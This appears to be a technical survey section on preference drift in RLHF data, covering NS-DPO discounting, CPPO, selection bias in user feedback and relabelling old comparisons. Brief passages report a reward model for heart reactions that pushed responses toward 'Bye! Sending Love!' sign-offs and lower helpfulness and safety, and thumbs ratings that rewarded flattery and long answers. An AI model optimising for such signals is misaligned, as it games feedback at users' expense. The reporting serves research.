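Facts can change while people's values stay the same. *CPPO* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of COVID-19, where government policies and public attitudes changed between the first cases and widespread immunity. Advice that annotators rightly preferred in 2020 could be wrong now. Code that they rightly preferred can also become wrong if a library removes a function it uses. Developers can often find the outdated records by topic, but this is harder when tastes change gradually. *AI Value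 Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) lists cultural drift, generational change and sudden changes in circumstances as reasons values change.

### Users with rising standards

Users may also judge responses of the same quality more harshly as better models become available. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, tested this using 1.26 million votes from Chatbot Arena, a public website where people compare responses from two anonymous models. Voters can choose either response, call a tie or say that both are bad. The votes were cast from May 2023 to August 2024 on pairs of models whose versions did not change.

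For the same pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, from an average of 17.1%. The share rose in all fourteen pairs that received many votes in both 2023 and 2024, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall. It also rose by 1.90 points a month among voters followed for at least a month, so a change in who was voting does not explain the rise. New voters were also harsher in their first recorded vote than earlier arrivals had been.

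Choices between the two responses were much more stable. Among 2024 votes that picked a winner, the stronger model's share showed no trend (0.00 points a month, with a standard error of 0.13). It had fallen by as much as 9 points during the first months of the study, when there were few votes, and then partly recovered. This suggests that comparisons change less over time than thumbs-up ratings or quality scores. But voters wrote new prompts each time, so the study did not test whether people would judge the same two texts the same way a year later. Changes in opposite directions could also have cancelled out in the average.

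Rising standards can still affect a reward model if the developer counts "both are bad" votes as ties. Suppose the better response wins two thirds of the votes that pick a winner, and every other vote counts as half a win for each side. If the share of votes that pick a winner falls from 64% to 50%, the estimated gap between the two responses' scores shrinks from 0.43 to 0.34, even though nobody has changed their mind about which response is better. The developer can avoid this by leaving out the "both are bad" votes or modelling them separately.

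Chen and colleagues also show how to correct absolute ratings. For each model, they estimated the monthly change from other models' pairs and subtracted it from that model's results. This reduced the average trend across 18 models from 1.40 points a month to 0.19. A developer could make the same correction by having people judge a fixed set of responses in every collection period.

### Discounting by age

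If preferences change steadily, a simple response is to trust old labels less. Son, Bankes and colleagues (2025), in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, do this with non-stationary DPO (NS-DPO), which multiplies the DPO loss by a discount factor $\gamma$ raised to the comparison's age:

$$L = -\gamma^{\,a}\,\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[h(y_c)-h(y_r)]\big), \qquad 0<\gamma<1.$$

Here $a$ is the number of periods between the comparison and the newest batch. With $\gamma = 0.95$, a comparison 5 periods old has a weight of $0.95^5 = 0.77$, and one 20 periods old has a weight of $0.95^{20} = 0.36$. If the log has 100 periods of equal size, its effective sample size is about 38% of the total number of comparisons. The length of a period matters as much as $\gamma$. A year-old comparison has a weight of 0.54 if periods are months but 0.07 if they are weeks.

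The same discount also works for training a reward model, which is where the derivation of NS-DPO starts. But the language model experiments only trained policies directly.

The theory allows preferences to change gradually or suddenly, but limits the total change. If $\theta^*_t$ are the parameters of the best policy in period $t$, it assumes that

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T-1}\lVert\theta^*_{t+1}-\theta^*_t\rVert_2 \le B_T,$$

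where $B_T$ is a known constant called the variation budget. The theory then sets $\gamma = 1-\sqrt{B_T/(dT)}$, where $d$ is the number of parameters, so more drift requires a steeper discount. With a fixed budget, the bound on the policy's shortfall shrinks in proportion to $n^{-1/4}$, where $n$ is the number of comparisons. Without drift, standard methods achieve $n^{-1/2}$. Halving the bound therefore takes 16 times as much data instead of 4 times. The proof covers a simple class of policies and requires some data from every period.

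In a small simulation with eight parameters, preferences changed gradually during the middle third of 100 periods. The total change was about 3.14, for which the formula gives a $\gamma$ of 0.94. Accuracy stayed above 80% for every $\gamma$ from 0.5 to 0.97, so the exact value hardly mattered. Using only the newest 33 periods, all after the change, worked about as well by the end of training but took longer.

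Son and colleagues then trained Llama 2 7B on three datasets with simulated drift and measured how often it ranked held-out pairs according to the newest preferences:

- **Survey opinions.** Labels moved gradually from American views to German, Japanese or Brazilian ones. NS-DPO had an accuracy above 60%, compared with about 55% for ordinary DPO. Adding the date to the prompt instead did not help much.
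- **UltraFeedback.** One reward model labelled the comparisons before a certain period and another labelled those after it. NS-DPO's advantage was greatest when the switch came late and reversed nearly all the labels. When it reversed 70% or fewer, ordinary DPO did about as well.
- **Anthropic's harmlessness prompts.** Labels changed from favouring helpfulness to favouring safety. NS-DPO's accuracy was more than 10 points higher when the change was gradual.

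Across the tests with sudden changes, the largest gaps were about 20 points. Without drift, NS-DPO matched DPO.

These results probably overstate the benefit for a real log. A change in guidelines would rarely reverse more than 70% of labels across all topics. For the sudden changes in the harmlessness test, the researchers also chose $\gamma$ using the date of the change, which gave every earlier comparison a weight below 1% and was almost the same as discarding the data from before a known change. Accuracy on stored pairs is also a poor measure of how well a policy writes, as Tang and colleagues found for offline training.

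Discounting by date treats all topics alike, so a two-year-old comparison between correct and incorrect arithmetic loses as much weight as an equally old one about a withdrawn safety rule. The experiments avoided this problem by assigning dates to comparisons at random. In a real log, a steep discount can remove rare skills, just as discarding by date can.

### Continual learning without old comparisons

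Some methods avoid storing old comparisons. Zhang and colleagues give two reasons for this: retraining on the whole history after every update is expensive, and privacy rules may prevent a developer from keeping people's data. Someone adapting an open model may also never have had access to its original data.

Their method, continual proximal policy optimisation (CPPO), starts from the previous policy and trains it on new prompts with a new reward model. To limit forgetting, it adds a penalty on each sampled response:

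$$\big(\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x) - \log\pi_{\text{prev}}(y\mid x)\big)^2.$$

CPPO gives each response one weight for learning and another for this penalty. Both weights go up if the response is probable and has a high reward, and both go down if it is improbable and has a low reward. If only the probability or only the reward is high, CPPO raises the learning weight and lowers the penalty weight, because the policy needs to change how often it generates that response.

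The main experiment used summaries of Reddit posts. The first task had 52,000 comparisons from a relationships forum, and the second had 40,000 from 28 other forums. A larger reward model trained on all the comparisons scored the policies:

| Method | After the first task | After both tasks |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, new data only | 2.63 | 2.50 |
| PPO, retrained on all data | 2.63 | 2.67 |
| CPPO, new data only | 3.18 | 3.21 |

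CPPO finished 0.54 points ahead of PPO retrained on everything, but it was already 0.55 points ahead after the first task, before there was any old data to reuse. The advantage therefore seems to come from better training in general, so the experiment does not show that old comparisons are unnecessary.

Forgetting is clearer in the reward models. After the first task, the reward model was right on 74.4% of that task's test comparisons. Training it on the second task alone reduced this accuracy to 69.7%. With a penalty on changes to important parameters, accuracy fell only to 72.0%.

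COVID-19 motivated CPPO, but the experiment changed the topics and left the judgements the same. CPPO also aims to satisfy old and new preferences together. That goal is right when an old skill is still useful, but when the developer has withdrawn a rule, the penalty preserves behaviour that the developer wants to remove.

Later work has not fully removed the need for old data. *LifeAlign* (2025) concentrates training on new or uncertain preferences and reports better retention than earlier methods. It still uses stored examples and, citing privacy, proposes a version without them as future work. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) has the model generate its own examples of earlier tasks and trains on them along with the new data. This eliminated forgetting in a test where a tiny model learned four operations on numbers one after another. The method preserves the model's current behavior,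 so it would also preserve outdated preferences unless the developer filtered the generated examples.

Forgetting may also depend on how the old and new goals are related. *Beyond Uniform Forgetting* (2026) studies this by training with DPO on one preference dataset after another and tracking individual pairs.

### Selection in user feedback

Most users give no feedback, which limits its value as an inexpensive way to keep labels current. In *WildReward* (2026), about 82% of 10,000 sampled follow-up messages to chatbots contained no feedback, and 17% contained negative feedback. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues at Meta (2025) found that only about 0.1% of chatbot messages received a heart, or "Love", reaction. These reactions were most common in emotional conversations, recommendations and personal writing, and users often gave them to end a chat.

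Optional user ratings create a missing-data problem, because the chance that a response gets rated depends on how good it is. Suppose 800 of 1,000 responses satisfy users. If 1% of satisfied users and 10% of dissatisfied ones rate the response, the log contains 8 positive ratings and 20 negative ones, and satisfaction appears to be 29% instead of 80%. Dividing each count by the fraction of that group who gave a rating corrects the estimate, as in inverse probability weighting, but those fractions cannot be estimated from the ratings alone.

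In *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, Morandi and Viswanathan (2026) used UltraFeedback to simulate selection bias in user feedback. The raw average was wrong by 25 to 43 percentage points. A statistical model that estimated quality by topic reduced the error to between 4 and 13 points when it had outside information about how often users respond, but only to between 22 and 33 points without it.

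Actions such as copying a response have a similar problem. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a copy as the product of two events, the user liking the response and the user acting on it. If users like 80% of both factual answers and casual replies, but copy half of the factual answers they like and only 5% of the casual replies they like, the copy rates are 40% and 4%. Treating every uncopied response as bad would then make the factual answers look ten times as good as the casual replies.

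Their method, ImplicitRM, estimates both probabilities for every response and uses them to divide uncopied responses into liked and disliked. It is unbiased if these estimates are correct. However, the copy rate gives only the product of the two probabilities, so a 4% rate could also mean that users like 5% of responses and copy 80% of those. Separating the two probabilities requires further assumptions or data. The experiments used datasets with known labels to simulate the missing feedback, so they do not show how well the method would separate the probabilities in a real product.

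Clicks also reflect things other than quality. Han and colleagues found that their reward model for heart reactions penalised valid refusals, though its average scores still had a correlation of 0.95 with actual reaction rates across ten model versions. Giving it substantial weight in training increased heart reactions by 28%, but led some responses to end with "Bye! Sending Love!" and reduced helpfulness and safety scores.

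Nie and colleagues found similar problems in Meta's character chats. Users often ignored a clarifying question and gave a thumbs-up to the final answer, so reward models trained on thumbs ratings favored long answers over useful questions. Ratings also clustered at the end of conversations, where flattery was common. The developers used these models only to help rank candidate responses, not as a direct target for reinforcement learning.

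Studies disagree about how useful such feedback is for training. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) calls it a noisy learning signal and notes that people who visit a site to test models ask different things from people doing everyday tasks. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, argue that the usual evaluations miss its value. Models given user feedback when revising responses fixed the targeted problems significantly more often, but AI judges frequently preferred the uncorrected versions. Both findings can be right, because using a complaint to repair one response is easier than using clicks to estimate average quality.

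Giving older feedback less weight does not correct selection bias, because recent clicks can be as unrepresentative as old ones. Paid annotators avoid most of this bias because they judge every pair they are assigned. A developer can measure the bias by having annotators judge a random sample of conversations, including those that received no feedback.

### Judging old pairs again

To find out which old labels are out of date, a developer can draw a random sample of pairs from each category of prompt, hide the old labels and ask two current annotators to judge each pair independently under the current rules. The old label and a new one will sometimes differ by chance, so the developer needs the disagreement between the two new judgements as a baseline.

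This baseline can be high. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) found conflicting preferences in about 39% of the 10,000 pairs in one dataset. Individuals are also inconsistent. In *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025), Keswani, Cousins and colleagues asked 404 people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney, repeating the same six choices over three to five sessions. On average, people gave an answer other than their most common one 6% to 20% of the time, and more often on harder choices. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) found that typical annotators were also inconsistent across similar prompts in two preference datasets.

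Let $D$ be the rate at which old and new labels disagree, and $N$ the rate at which two new labels disagree. If old and new annotators are equally noisy, an unchanged preference produces disagreement with probability $N$ and a reversed one with probability $1-N$. The share of preferences that have really changed is then

$$f = \frac{D-N}{1-2N}.$$

Simply subtracting $N$ from $D$ would underestimate the change, because noise sometimes hides a reversal. An invented log shows how this can guide decisions:

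| Category | Old and new disagree | Two new labels disagree | Changed preferences | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic and code | 11% | 10% | 1% | Keep |
| Creative writing | 36% | 35% | 3% | Keep |
| Health advice | 26% | 14% | 17% | Relabel pairs affected by new facts |
| Borderline refusals | 44% | 20% | 40% | Relabel or discard |

Creative writing has more disagreement than health advice but far fewer changed preferences. With 400 pairs per category, the estimate of changed preferences has a standard error of about 3 to 4 points in most rows. In creative writing the standard error is about 11 points, because noise makes changes harder to detect. The developer would need a larger sample in that category before trusting the 3% estimate.

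To find out why labels have changed, the developer can ask some current annotators to apply the old guidelines. If their labels match the old ones, the new guidelines explain the change. If they don't, the cause may be different annotators, rising standards or new facts. Keswani and colleagues suggest giving recent choices more weight when preferences have really changed, and using training methods that tolerate errors when people are merely inconsistent.

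Once the sample shows where labels have changed, a model could relabel the rest more cheaply, but the evidence for this is mixed. *Data-adaptive Safety Rules for Training Reward Models* (2025) relabelled Anthropic's public comparisons using explicit safety rules and presents the results as a sign that such relabelling can improve on human labels. In *Investigating on RLHF methodology* (2024), a language model and human assessors agreed on only about 50% of a test set, no better than chance. Comparing the model's labels with the newly judged sample would reveal such poor agreement before the model relabelled the whole log.

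The model used for relabelling must also reflect the current rules. *RLTHF* (2025) trained a reward model on existing human labels and reversed those that contradicted its predictions, which were 25% of Anthropic's comparisons and 20% of a summarisation dataset. The win rates of policies trained with DPO on the new labels rose from 51.0% to 55.7% and from 59.4% to 60.2%, respectively. This method can correct isolated mistakes, but it cannot detect a change to a whole rule. A reward model trained on outdated labels would reverse the few that already follow the new rule.

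Relabelling an entire old log by hand is rarely worth the money, because judging an old pair costs about as much as judging a new one from the current model. It makes more sense when the old pairs cover something new data lacks, such as specialist medical questions or attacks that users seldom attempt.
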